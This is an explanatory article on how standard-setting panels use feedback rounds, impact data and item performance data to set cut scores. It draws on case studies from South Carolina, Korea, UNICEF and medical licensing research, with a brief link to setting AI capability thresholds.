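# Impact data and feedback rounds in standard-setting panels, and what they imply for AI thresholds

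## What are panel members shown between rounds of judgment?

In standard setting, a testing agency decides how well a person must do on a test to pass it or to reach a level such as "proficient". School systems, licensing boards and language examiners all use it. The result is a cut score, the lowest score needed to pass or reach that level. The agency usually convenes a panel of people who know the subject and the examinees, often teachers or members of the profession, and asks each for a judgment. Panel members are called panelists in recent work and judges in older studies.

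Panelists recommend a cut score, but a body such as a state board of education or a medical board usually decides whether to adopt, adjust or reject it (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *Setting Performance Standards*). The panel translates a policy, typically a few sentences on what a "proficient" pupil can do, into a point on a score scale, and reasonable people will put that point in different places. Cizek and colleagues add that measurement specialists no longer think of a panel as searching for a boundary that already exists.

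Most panels judge in more than one round. A round is one complete set of individual judgments, and between rounds staff usually give panelists some feedback and a chance to revise. The feedback may include impact data, the share of examinees who would fail, or reach each level, at a proposed cut score. Cut scores often shift after panelists see these figures, and specialists disagree about whether the figures should influence the cut score at all. People who write AI safety rules face a related choice when they set a capability threshold, the level of AI capability (or of a proxy such as training compute) at which extra duties or safeguards apply. They can set the threshold with or without knowing which existing models would cross it.

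### The borderline examinee and two routes to a cut score

The two methods that come up most often both depend on an imagined borderline examinee, whom some writers call "minimally competent", who only just meets the standard. A panelist who pictures a good or typical candidate is answering the wrong question. The Florida Department of Education's *Florida B.E.S.T. 2022–2023 Technical Report* describes how the state's panelists prepared. They took the test themselves, then wrote out what a student who "just barely" enters each level knows and can do, which narrowed their attention to the most basic skills that the level requires.

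In the Angoff method, panelists estimate the chance that a borderline examinee would answer each test question correctly. William Angoff suggested it in 1971, in a footnote to a simpler scheme in which panelists only answer yes or no. According to *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), panelists are usually told to imagine 100 candidates who would barely qualify and estimate what percentage of them would get the question right. The sum of a panelist's probabilities across all the questions is the score that panelist expects a borderline examinee to earn. This is the panelist's cut score, and the panel's cut score is the mean across panelists. *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module by Cizek, gives an example with 13 panelists and 10 questions. Their final ratings average 73.8 percent, or 7.38 questions, which is rounded up to a pass mark of 8 because examinees can only earn whole-number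 scores.

In the bookmark method, staff print the questions one to a page, easiest first, and each panelist marks the place where a borderline examinee would stop succeeding. Panelists therefore don't have to make a separate estimate for every question. Most panels define success as a 67 percent chance of a correct answer, according to Cizek and colleagues, though some use 50 percent.

It is easy to mistake the page number for the cut score. Cizek and colleagues take an example from a British reading test for 11-year-olds, worth 50 points. None of the 12 panelists went past page 6 of the booklet when marking where the lowest level began, yet the cut score came out between 15 and 16 points. A pupil with a 67 percent chance on the question on page 6 also has some chance on each of the harder questions after it, and those chances add up. To make the conversion, staff use a statistical model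 that puts the ability of examinees and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In the simplest, the Rasch model, an examinee of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ)).

The probability of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 67 percent when ability exceeds difficulty by 0.708. So a bookmark on the same page sets a higher cut score under the 67 percent rule than under the 50 percent rule.

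### Three rounds in South Carolina

One panel that followed this sequence met in Columbia, South Carolina, in February 2017 to recommend where the lowest third-grade reading level, "Not Met 1", should end. From the 2017–18 school year, state law required children who finished third grade at that level to repeat the grade unless they qualified for an exemption. Data Recognition Corporation ran the panel and described the process in its *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report*.

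Twenty-five panelists sat at five tables. About two thirds were classroom teachers, and the median panelist had 15 years of experience in education. They practised the method, discussed the descriptions of the two levels, wrote profiles of a student just passing out of the lowest level, and took the reading test as if they were students. Each then received a booklet of 49 questions in order of difficulty. The company asked them to find the last question that 50 out of 100 students just passing into the higher level would answer correctly.

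Panelists worked individually in Round 1, which took up much of the first afternoon. Their bookmarks ranged from page 2 to page 16. Staff then gave each table a sheet with its own members' bookmarks and some summary statistics. Panelists first checked that the sheet listed their page correctly, which catches recording errors, and then explained their choices to one another by referring to the borderline student. They had not yet seen how many children would be held back under any of these bookmarks.

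The next morning, each panelist placed a bookmark again, alone. After this second round, the tables received and discussed their new results, and each table leader presented the table's cut score and the reasons for it to the whole room. Staff waited until after these presentations to show the panel its median page and the impact data, which gave the share of students who would fall into each level. These shares were calculated from the results of all the children who took the test in spring 2016 and were not broken down by student group.

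In Round 3, panelists again made their judgments individually. The company took the median bookmark at each table, and the median of those five was page 6. The question on that page had a difficulty of −1.5534 on the Rasch scale, which was also the cut score under the 50 percent rule. This cut score would have put 5.3 percent of the 2016 test-takers in the lowest level. Staff showed the panel this result in a final debriefing, and the recommendation went to the state's Department of Education. The agenda had allowed for a fourth round "if necessary". On the closing questionnaire, 24 of the 25 panelists rated the impact data "very useful", but that rating doesn't show what they did with the data.

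This order is fairly standard. Cizek and colleagues describe a similar one for the yes-or-no version of the Angoff method. After Round 1, panelists learn how their ratings compare with other panelists' ratings or with real examinees' results. By the end of Round 2, they learn how many examinees would pass and fail. The final cut score comes from the last round alone. In Florida, the panels for most subjects had four rounds. They saw impact data before the third round and reference data before the fourth. Reference data are results from another test or an earlier standard that panelists can use for comparison. Florida used the cut scores of its previous test and the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test of samples of school students. Staff marked the booklet page that would match each.

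### Panel feedback, item performance data and impact data

After Round 1, South Carolina's tables received panel feedback, which shows panelists how their own cut scores compare with those of the other panelists. It can be just a list of bookmarks. The Florida Department of Education used medians for each table and for the room, and for its youngest grades added the lowest and highest bookmarks, the range and the standard deviation. It preferred medians because page numbers only put questions in order. The increase in difficulty from page 10 to page 11 may differ from the increase from page 30 to page 31, so an average of page numbers has no clear meaning. Florida's panelists could also see how their cut score compared with those that panels for neighbouring grades were recommending, to avoid pairing a demanding grade 3 standard with a lax one for grade 4.

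This feedback can show a panelist that her judgments are far from her colleagues', but she can't tell from it who is right. A panelist whose judgment differs from the rest may have misread the instructions, or may be the only one to have noticed that a question is harder than it looks, and the numbers will be the same in both cases.

Item performance data show how examinees actually did on each question, most simply as the percentage who answered it correctly. A panelist who thought that 90 in 100 borderline examinees would answer a question correctly may find that only 55 percent of all examinees did. This strongly suggests that the estimate was too high, since borderline examinees should on average do worse than a group that includes many stronger ones. It is harder to tell how much too high, because the percentage covers everyone who took the test. Ricker notes that figures for borderline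 examinees alone would be a better comparison, but that panels often cannot get them.

The Council of Europe's 2009 manual on linking language examinations to its scale of proficiency levels describes "reality feedback" as a way round this. Staff compute a provisional cut score from Round 1, identify the real students who scored near it, and report the percentage of that group who answered each question correctly. Staff must choose how wide a band of scores to include. A narrow band contains few students, so the percentages are unreliable, while a wide band includes students who are not borderline. The manual suggests going one standard error of measurement (the typical size of the chance error in a test score) to either side of the provisional cut. The technique assumes that the provisional cut is already roughly right. If it is badly wrong, the panel sees results from students who are not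 borderline. Even perfect figures for the right group show only what those students can do now, not what the standard should require of them.

Panelists in a bookmark meeting have some item performance data from the start, because staff use examinees' results to order the items in the booklet. Angoff panelists start without such data unless staff supply it.

Impact data describe how the whole group of examinees performed on the whole test. For every page of the booklet, the Florida Department of Education worked out the matching test score and the percentage of students who had reached at least that score. A panelist in grade 3 mathematics who put a bookmark on page 16 could read on that page that 83 percent of the state's students would meet the standard, and could check other pages to compare alternatives. The South Carolina report mentions only the distribution at the panel's own median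 cut, which gives a panelist much less to explore.

The impact figure depends on which examinees staff count. Florida left out private-school and home-educated pupils and anyone who had taken the test on paper. South Carolina used results from children tested in 2016 to inform a rule that would first apply to children two years behind them. A panelist also cannot tell from a failure rate alone whether a cut score is too high. If 30 percent would fail, the cut score may be too high, the teaching may have been poor, or 30 percent of the examinees may not be ready.

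Authors use the phrase "normative data" for any information about how examinees performed. For Cizek, in an Angoff panel, it usually means the difficulty of individual questions, and Ricker discusses studies of question difficulties under the same heading. The Florida Department of Education calls its impact data "normative". So a finding that "normative data" changed panelists' judgments could be about the percentage of examinees who got question 12 right or the percentage who would fail the whole test, and readers can tell which only from the description of the procedure.

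### An invented panel of five

In this invented example, five panelists set a cut score for a 40-question test that 200 people have taken. In Round 1, their individual cut scores are 22, 24, 26, 28 and 35. The mean is 27 and the median is 26.

To prepare impact data, staff sort the 200 scores and count how many lie below each possible cut. Twenty-eight people scored 23 or less, so a cut of 24 would fail 28 people, or 14 percent. Another 20 scored 24 or 25, so a cut of 26 would fail 48. Twelve scored 26 and 14 scored 27. Adding each group in turn gives the counts in the table.

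| Cut score | Examinees below it | Share who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 28 | 14% |
| 26 | 48 | 24% |
| 27 | 60 | 30% |
| 28 | 74 | 37% |

If the panel moves its cut from 27 to 28, the 14 people who scored exactly 27 go from passing to failing, and the failure rate rises by seven percentage points. When the panel's cut is the mean of five members' cuts, one member can cause this one-point increase by raising her own cut by five points.

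Moving the cut score by one point changes the pass rate more where scores bunch together than where they are sparse. Florida's real figures for grade 3 mathematics show the same unevenness from page to page. Moving a bookmark from page 24 to page 25 left the share of students who met the standard at 72 percent after rounding, while moving it from page 66 to page 67 cut that share from 10 percent to 6.

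The number of people who fail also depends on which average the panel uses. The invented panel would fail 48 people using the median and 60 using the mean. The difference comes from the panelist at 35, without whom the mean would be 25. The Council of Europe warns in its manual that one or two people who stubbornly hold an extreme position or have misunderstood the procedure can distort the mean. It offers the median, or an average that leaves out the most extreme values, as more robust choices. Rounding can also change who fails. If the panelist at 35 came down to 33, the mean would be 26.6. Rounding up to 27 would fail the 12 people who scored 26, and rounding down would pass them. The manual advises asking which mistake would be worse, passing someone who falls short of the standard or failing someone who meets it.

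The panelist whose own cut was 28 learns from panel feedback that she is the second most demanding of the five, one point above the mean. The table shows that her cut would fail 37 percent of examinees, while the panel's would fail 30 percent. She might also ask how people near the provisional cut did on a question she was unsure about, but only 14 people scored exactly 27. If half of them got the question right, the standard error of that 50 percent would be about 13 percentage points, too large for her to correct an estimate of 60 percent with any confidence. Staff would have to widen the band of scores around 27 to include more people.

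### Why panels judge more than once

One reason for a second round is that people misunderstand the task. The Council of Europe observes that even experienced teachers find it abstract and difficult to judge an imagined borderline student, and that all variations of the Angoff method now use several rounds for this reason. The panelist at 35 in the invented example, for instance, may have pictured an average student instead of a borderline one. A subtler error arises because many people are reluctant to give estimates close to 0 or 100 percent. On a test with many questions that are far too hard for the borderline student, this caution raises each of those estimates a little, so the sum is too high. The cut score comes out too low when most questions are very easy for that student. Panelists are unlikely to notice this habit in themselves, but comparing their estimates with real results,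 question by question, can reveal it.

Panelists also know different things. One may know that schools teach a certain topic only after the test date, another that the wording of question 9 misleads good candidates. Discussion lets them share this knowledge before they judge again. According to Ricker, it is also meant to bring judgments closer together. Researchers in this field use "convergence" for a fall in the spread of cut scores from one round to the next. In South Carolina and Florida, each panelist returned to the booklet after the discussion and made a new judgment alone, so the discussion does not have to end in a vote or a negotiated number.

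Impact data also help panelists judge whether a cut score is believable. A panelist who has worked through 40 questions one at a time may have no idea what her estimates imply for a real group of candidates. Ricker even writes that without impact data, panels cannot assess whether a cut score is realistic. If a proposed pass mark would fail nine in ten trainees whom their supervisors consider ready to practise, something has probably gone wrong, and the panel would want to know before the mark reaches the licensing board. The failure rate alone will not show where the mistake is, so panelists have to look for it in the questions and in their picture of the borderline examinee.

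Holding the impact data back until a later round also lets anyone who reads the record compare the number panelists chose from the questions alone with the number they chose after learning who would fail.

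## Do cut scores move after panels see examinee results, and which way?

Cut scores usually move after panelists see how examinees did, though not always downwards. A panelist who learns that her pass mark would fail half the candidates has an obvious reason to lower it. In a 2003 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier Angoff studies, Hurtz and Auerbach found that cut scores tended to fall when panelists saw normative data and to rise when panelists discussed their estimates. However, Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, notes that researchers who later examined 18 medical licensing panels found no such general fall.

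Angoff panels usually see examinee results as question difficulties, so we can't tell from the pooled result whether learning the failure rate leads panelists to lower a cut score.

### Impact data in seven panels, item performance data in 18

*The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score* (Saunders and Linton, 1985) looked at impact data specifically. Seven panels, with 161 judges in total, set cut scores using a version of the Angoff method. The judges then considered how many examinees would pass and fail at various cut scores, and revised their own. Four panels worked on reading and mathematics tests for grades 6 and 8, and two on tests in the same subjects for college students. The seventh worked on a 51-item checklist for observing new teachers in the classroom.

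Across the seven panels, the average cut score did not change in any consistent way, but the spread consistently fell, and judges who started with unusually high or low cut scores tended to become more moderate. Saunders and Linton also found a high negative correlation between a judge's first cut score and the later change to it. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a judge whose first figure was high partly by accident will probably give a lower one the second time, whatever she sees in between. If the spread is the same in both rounds and the two rounds correlate at r, the correlation between the first judgment and the change is −√((1 − r)/2). That is −0.5 when r is 0.5, even if nobody has learned anything. But this effect alone would not narrow the spread, and the spread narrowed in these panels.

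The 18 licensing panels saw a different kind of result. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014) examined these panels, which came from three medical licensing examinations. As Peabody describes the procedure, panelists rated the questions, received performance data for each one, and then gave their final ratings. The data showed how examinees in each tenth of the score range had done on the question and what percentage had chosen each wrong answer. Panelists cannot read a failure rate from these figures, so any change in the cut score came from many separate changes to their ratings of particular questions.

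In all 18 panels, the cut score changed by a statistically significant amount after panelists saw the data. The spread among panelists generally fell. Margolis and Clauser judged the resulting change in the failure rate to be more than trivial for most panels.

Margolis (2011) finds much the same pattern reassuring in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, a dissertation that also covers 18 panels from three examinations. Because the cut scores did not move systematically in one direction, Margolis infers that judges were not simply replacing their own view of the content with the examinees' results. On this interpretation, both the changes and the narrower spread support the procedure.

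That inference is weaker than it looks, because panelists who simply copied the data would not move in a fixed direction either. Suppose the item performance data imply that a borderline examinee would score 65 on a test. One panel starts with a cut score of 70 and another with 60, and both switch to 65. The first panel's cut score falls by five points, the second's rises by five, and the average change is zero. Because the direction of change doesn't show whether panelists deferred to the data, a researcher has to measure how far each panel's cut score was from the score the data imply, both before and after the panel saw the data.

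The 2014 article puts more weight on the practical effect, which seems more useful for a licensing board because the board has to decide who may practise. In most of these exercises, the number of candidates who would fail changed noticeably after panelists saw the data, though this does not show whether the change was an improvement.

### A Korean cut score that fell and a child-development standard that rose

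A panel for the Korean Medical Licensing Examination changed its cut score more than most panels did. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022) reports the change round by round. The panel's 14 physicians met for 800 minutes over two days and reviewed 320 questions from that year's written examination. They used the yes/no Angoff method, so each panelist's cut score was the number of questions they marked "yes".

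In Round 1, the physicians voted without seeing any results from the panel or from examinees. They discussed their votes for 90 minutes, and before they voted again, staff showed them how the panel had voted on the questions, each panelist's cut score, the panel's average, and the pass rate that average would produce. The discussion, panel feedback, and impact data therefore all came between the same two votes. The panel repeated this cycle until the cut score nearly stopped moving. The last column of the table applies each round's failure rate to the 3,305 people who had taken the examination.

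| Round | Cut score (out of 320) | Standard error of the panel's mean | Share who would fail | Examinees who would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 4.45 | 11.8% | 390 |
| 2 | 206 | 2.20 | 7.1% | 233 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.22 | 5.4% | 178 |
| 4 | 199 | 1.05 | 5.2% | 172 |
| 5 | 198 | 0.91 | 4.9% | 161 |

The cut score fell by 19 raw points, from 67.8 to 61.9 percent of the questions, and 17 of those points were lost by Round 3. The standard error was 4.45 points, so a different group of 14 similar physicians might have started about nine points higher or lower, which is about half the size of the drop.

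Before Round 1, the physicians had also said what failure rates they would accept. They used the Hofstee method, in which each panelist names the lowest and highest acceptable cut scores and failure rates, and staff combine these limits with the actual score distribution to find a pass mark. The panel's limits for the failure rate were 3.43 and 11.3 percent. Its Round 1 cut score would have failed 11.8 percent, slightly above its upper limit, so the panelists had a reason to lower the cut score once they saw that figure.

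This can't be the whole explanation, because the failure rate was well within the panel's limits by Round 2, yet the cut score kept falling. Panelists may have been deferring to one another. They may also have had in mind the existing rule, which sets the pass mark at 60 percent of the total, or 192 points. The panel began 25 points above that mark and finished six above it. When the physicians repeated the Hofstee exercise after Round 2, the highest failure rate they would accept had also dropped, to 10.1 percent, and the Hofstee pass mark had dropped from 208 to 204.

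The yes/no format may have made the panel easier to sway. Ricker cites experiments by Chinn and Hertz (2002) in which judges found yes/no decisions easier than percentage estimates, but the final yes/no cut scores were far more influenced by examinee data and less stable from round to round. One possible reason is that a small change of mind can move a yes/no cut score further. A panelist who lowers her estimate for one item from 55 to 45 percent lowers her cut score by a tenth of a point, while the same change in a yes/no panel may switch her answer from yes to no and lower it by a full point.

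Cut scores rose after a similar combination of feedback when UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, set a standard for early childhood development. Its index, the ECDI2030, scores answers from a mother or other caregiver about what a child can do. Countries use it to report the share of young children who are developmentally on track. Petrowski, de Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Establishing performance standards for child development*, convened 15 experts from 13 countries to set cut scores for children aged 24, 36 and 48 months. For each skill, the experts imagined 100 caregivers of children who were only just on track and estimated how many would report that their child had it.

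After Round 1, the experts saw their own cut scores, the group's mean, median and range, and the percentage of children in Mexico and the State of Palestine who would count as on track. They discussed these results, focusing on the items where they had agreed or disagreed most, and then rated again alone. On the 36-item draft of the index, the mean cut score rose from 7.0 to 7.7 for the youngest children, from 17.1 to 18.4 for the middle group and from 26.7 to 28.0 for the oldest. The spread of cut scores fell for all three age groups.

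The rise at 24 months is easy to understand. The first cut score put 98 percent of the children in each country on track, so an expert who believes that more than 2 percent of toddlers are behind would conclude that it was too low. The median cut score rose from 4.7 to 6.8, and 97 percent of the children still met it. This explanation fits the rise at 48 months less well, because fewer of the older children had met the first cut score and the experts still raised it. Discussion may account for some of the rise, since Hurtz and Auerbach found that it tends to push cut scores up.

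The project used the impact data again after the panel had finished, this time openly as a reason for choosing the cut scores. Petrowski and colleagues converted the panel's cut scores to the final 20-item index and considered a range around each. For children of 24 months, the average was 5.6, and the project chose the top of the range, which rounded to 7, because of its estimated effect on the share of children on track. For 48 months, the average was 15.9, and the project chose the bottom of the range, which rounded to 15, for a similar reason. The impact data thus led to a stricter standard at 24 months and a more lenient one at 48 months. Relative to the length of the test, both adjustments were larger than the change in the panel's mean between rounds.

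### The distance between the first cut score and the examinees

Whether a panel raises or lowers its cut score after seeing examinee results probably depends largely on where it started. Accurate results give panelists a reason to lower the cut score if they expected too much of examinees, and to raise it if they expected too little. If most panels in a meta-analysis had started too high, it would find that the data lower cut scores on average. That average would be correct for those panels but a poor guide to which way a new panel will move.

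Researchers don't agree on whether judges more often underestimate or overestimate how borderline examinees will do. Among the studies Peabody reviews, Impara and Plake (1998) found that judges usually underestimated their performance, while Goodwin (1999) found that judges were more likely to overestimate it. Shepard (1995) found that estimates were too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones. After seeing item performance data, a panel with Shepard's pattern would raise its estimates for easy questions and lower them for hard ones, and whether its cut score rose or fell would depend on the mix of questions in the test.

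In a Chicago hospital, Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments*, asked 12 physicians to set a pass mark for a 35-question test on telemetry, the continuous monitoring of patients' heart rhythms. After a first set of judgments, the physicians saw what percentage of residents and of cardiology fellows had answered each question correctly in a pilot, and judged every question again. Trainees had averaged 97.5 percent on the four questions where the physicians raised their estimates most, and 49.5 percent on the four where they lowered them most. The pass mark rose from 86.2 to 86.9 percent, which chance could easily explain (P = 0.23).

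This result came from an unusual kind of standard, used in mastery learning, where trainees who miss the pass mark practise more and try again until they reach it. The judges therefore imagined a trainee who was ready to work safely with little or no supervision, instead of a borderline examinee. They also knew that the pilot group had received no formal teaching on telemetry, and low scores from untrained people are a poor reason to expect less of trained ones. When judges had first rated a question at close to 100 percent, even a weak pilot result hardly changed their rating. At the pass mark, 42 of the 44 people in the pilot would have failed. That failure rate would be alarming in an ordinary licensing examination, but here it mainly meant that the course was needed.

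Prenner and colleagues conclude that showing such data is unimportant under the mastery method, but one panel of 12 at one hospital is thin support for a general rule. Other mastery panels have raised their pass marks after seeing results. Prenner and colleagues describe an earlier exercise at their own institution, on inserting a central venous catheter, in which judges raised the pass mark slightly after seeing trainees' results. In a later study, the judges saw that trainees were arriving better prepared each year and that many exceeded the pass mark before any training, so they raised it substantially. These judges had learned that their standard no longer demanded much, which is more relevant than the scores of people who had never taken the course.

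The kind of data probably matters as well. Impact data give every panelist the same figure for the whole test, so if most panelists think a 12 percent failure rate is too high, they share a reason to lower their cut scores. Item performance data give each panelist dozens of separate comparisons, some suggesting that she expected too much and others too little. One would therefore expect larger shifts within a panel after impact data. The Korean panel fits that expectation, but Saunders and Linton's seven panels moved in no consistent direction after seeing impact data. No study here gave the two kinds of data to comparable panels.

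### Panelists who move while the average stays still

A panel's cut score can barely change even when many of its members change their minds, because the score is an average and increases offset decreases. The telemetry panel's cut score moved by 0.7 of a percentage point, but individual judges' pass marks moved up or down by about twice that on average. Seven of the 12 judges raised their marks and three lowered theirs. The judge with the lowest mark went from 77.7 to 82.1 percent, and one of those with the highest marks went from 91.7 to 89.3 percent.

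A judge's total can stay almost the same even when many of the individual judgments change. One physician in the telemetry panel changed 19 of 35 judgments, yet their total fell by only half a percentage point. Altogether, the judges revised about a fifth of their 420 judgments. This is close to what Norcini, Shea and Kanya found in 1988, according to Ricker. Their judges used examinee data about a quarter of the time, and the average change per question was small. The changes tended to be on questions that judges had first rated as very easy or very hard. Novaković (2008) found a similar pattern in *The influence of performance data on awarders’ estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, which studied a British panel for a fitness-teaching certificate. Judges who had seen item performance data changed 11 of their 28 estimates on average, yet the pass mark fell by only one mark.

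A reader who sees only the average before and after could therefore conclude that panelists ignored the data when they had used them heavily. In Saunders and Linton's panels, the average did not shift consistently, but the judges at the extremes did move. A reader could also make the opposite mistake, because one or two people can shift a panel's average. A testing agency that wants to know whether its panelists are exercising independent judgment needs their individual figures.

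### How many examinees a small shift affects

Moving a cut score by one point affects more people where scores bunch together, but it can change the number of failures by a larger proportion where scores are sparse. Suppose scores on a test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A cut score at the average fails half the examinees, and raising it by one point fails another 4 percent of examinees. A cut score 15 points below the average fails 6.7 percent, and raising it by one point fails another 1.4 percent. The second change increases the number of failures by about a fifth, compared with 8 percent for the first. Licensing examinations often resemble the second case, since most candidates pass.

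In Korea, the panel's cut score would have passed 88 percent of candidates after the first round and 95 percent after the last. The number failing would have dropped from 390 to 161, so 229 more candidates would have qualified after the feedback rounds. Even the last change in the cut score, from 199 to 198, would have affected about 11 people. The exercise was a trial, and the official 60 percent rule stayed in force.

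In a small class, the failure rate moves in larger jumps as the pass mark changes. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* compares pass marks for 73 students instead of tracking one panel over time, but the same arithmetic applies. In that comparison, 21 students fail at a pass mark of 64.67 percent and 26 fail at 68.20 percent, so raising the pass mark by 3.5 percentage points raises the failure rate by almost seven. A third pass mark, 64.48 percent, fails the same 21 students as 64.67 percent because no one scored between the two.

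Rounding to whole questions can also cancel a shift in the cut score. The telemetry panel's pass mark rose from 86.2 to 86.9 percent, which is 30.2 to 30.4 questions out of 35. Both round up to 31, so the requirement did not change. An equal rise from 85.5 to 86.2 percent would have raised it from 30 questions to 31, and every trainee who scored exactly 30 would have had to retrain.

For these reasons, neither the size of the shift in points nor its statistical significance is enough to judge its importance. Margolis and Clauser were right to also calculate the change in the failure rate. A panel report could easily give all three, along with the number of examinees whose scores fell between the two cut scores.

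### The missing comparison group

Almost all of this evidence compares a panel's judgments before and after it sees new information, and the researcher attributes the difference to that information. But by the second judgment, panelists have also had more practice, more time to think and often a long discussion with colleagues. The Korean physicians had all of these between Round 1 and Round 2, plus the panel feedback. The child-development experts received their impact data and the group's cut scores together. Two studies, one by Saunders and Linton and the other by Prenner and colleagues, isolated the data better because they describe the second judgment as a response to the data alone, but neither had a panel that judged twice without seeing data.

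Novaković came closer to a comparison by having the same seven judges set pass marks for two similar tests. The judges discussed both tests but saw item performance data for only one, and the pass mark moved only on that test. This is weak evidence because it comes from one mark on one test, and the meeting with data always came second. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* summarises an earlier design, used by Swanson and colleagues in 1990, that introduced each type of feedback separately. Judges rated alone, then after feedback on the panel's ratings, then after seeing candidates' results. Agreement was highest in the second round, before judges saw the results, so not every fall in spread after mixed feedback should be credited to examinee data.

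Poor reporting is another difficulty. Brandon's 2004 review of research on the Angoff method, as Peabody recounts it, found that many descriptions of procedures were too brief and that some of the studies conducted outside real standard-setting meetings were of poor quality. Brandon called for experiments that vary the steps of the method. Researchers have since run several with item performance data, and in some they falsified part of the data. For impact data, the obvious experiment would randomly assign panelists to two groups, give both the same discussion and panel feedback, and show only one the failure rate. A comparison group like this for the Korean panel would have shown how many of its 19 points came from knowing the pass rate.

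## Does item performance data improve judgments or replace them?

Panelists who haven't seen examinee results are poor at estimating how hard a question is. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members estimated how borderline students would do on each of 120 questions. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.437 with the percentage of students who answered correctly, and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in difficulty. Five language models working from the same material reached 0.552. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* compared eight panelists' estimates with a statistical model of 358 students' answers. On a 90-question test, the panelists were off by 14 percentage points on average, and the most accurate panelist was off by 12.

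Panelists notice the problem themselves. McManus, Chis and colleagues (2014) report in *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* that examiners for MRCP(UK), the membership examination of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, often remarked that their numbers were "being plucked from thin air". The paper concludes from earlier research that Angoff judgments are close to random without examinee data and too heavily influenced by the data when panelists have them. This dilemma is real, but "close to random" is an overstatement, since a correlation of 0.437 is well above zero.

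An Angoff estimate combines a judgment of how hard the question is with a judgment of how able a borderline examinee is. Item performance data can correct the judgment of difficulty, but the judgment of ability is the standard itself, which the panel is there to set. It is often impossible to tell which judgment is wrong. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two panels of six dental specialists rated the same 20 multiple-choice questions without seeing students' results, and their median pass marks were 49.75 and 66.12 percent. The panels may have disagreed about the questions, the standard, or both.

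Ideally, panelists would use the data to correct their sense of how hard the questions are and keep their own view of the standard. But they could also just copy the figures, and the agency would get its own data back. The two behaviors are hard to tell apart in an experiment that uses only accurate data, because both bring the estimates closer to the figures. False data make the difference easier to see, because a panelist who checks each figure against what she knows should follow the accurate ones more closely than the false ones.

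### False data for some of the questions

Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, ran two studies of this kind for a medical licensing examination. Peabody describes how they falsified the data. In the first study, they randomly moved the figures for about half the questions up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. These changes were fairly small. In the second, they gave half the questions another question's results, so a hard question could appear with the results of an easy one.

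In both studies, panelists substantially changed their estimates whether or not the data were accurate. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the same people rated questions with accurate data and questions with inaccurate data. Extra practice or more time to think might have changed their estimates, but wouldn't have drawn them towards wrong figures.

These panelists had no particular reason to distrust a testing agency's figures about its own test. In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) therefore warned three new panels that some of the figures were wrong, without saying which. They reused the questions and false data from 2009, told panelists about the earlier experiment, and instructed them to use a figure only if they believed it. The new panels relied on the data less than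 the earlier ones had, but the accuracy of a figure still made little difference to how much panelists changed their estimates. The warning seems to have lowered their trust in all the figures, and their medical knowledge did little to help them pick out the false ones.

The size of the warning's effect is uncertain because Mee and colleagues compared these panels with earlier ones instead of randomly choosing which panelists to warn. The finding that panelists failed to tell true data from false is better established, because it comes from comparing questions within the same panels.

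A panelist who cares only about accuracy would do much the same. Suppose her own estimates have a typical error of 14 points, and a figure based on 400 examinees has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the figure a weight of

14² / (14² + 2.5²) = 0.97.

In other words, she should nearly copy the figure. Now suppose she learns that half the figures are wrong by 20 points and she can't tell which. The average squared error of a figure rises from about 6 to about 206, and the best weight to give each figure falls to 0.49, whether or not it is one of the wrong ones.

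Copying accurate data improves predictions, so the worry has to be about the standard. The wording of the examiners' task matters. McManus and colleagues describe the UK examiners as first estimating what proportion of just-passing candidates *should* know the answer to a question. After a discussion, they learned what proportion of such candidates had answered it correctly, if it had appeared in an earlier examination, and could revise again. Suppose an examiner thinks 80 percent of barely qualified doctors should recognise a dangerous drug interaction, then learns that 55 percent do. Her estimate was a bad one if she meant it as a prediction, but if she was setting a requirement, the figure shows only that many candidates fall short of it, and changing her estimate to 55 would abandon the requirement.

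### Forty-six physicians and inverted figures

Peabody analysed three live exercises in which physicians helped to set pass marks for certification examinations. In one of them, the panelists were mistakenly shown inverted figures, the most extreme false data of all. These panelists worked alone and online. For each of 120 questions, a physician gave an answer and estimated what percentage of minimally qualified candidates would get it right. The software then showed the correct answer and a conditional p-value, and the physician could revise the estimate before moving on.

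A conditional p-value is the percentage of examinees exactly at the existing pass mark who should answer the question correctly, according to a statistical model. Staff calculate it because too few real examinees score exactly at the pass mark. It comes from the Rasch formula, with the existing pass mark in place of an examinee's ability:

P = e^(B − D) / (1 + e^(B − D)),

where B is that pass mark and D is the question's difficulty. If B is 1 and D is 0, P is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73 percent. The inverted figure for this question is 27 percent, which is what the formula gives if B and D trade places. The true figures for the first two questions were 93 and 80 percent, and the 46 physicians saw 7 and 20.

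The average correlation between the physicians' estimates and these false figures rose from −0.10 before the physicians saw the figures to 0.21 afterwards. Peabody nevertheless concludes that most of the physicians ignored the figures almost entirely, and attributes the rise to six who ended with correlations above 0.6. The average estimate did not change significantly.

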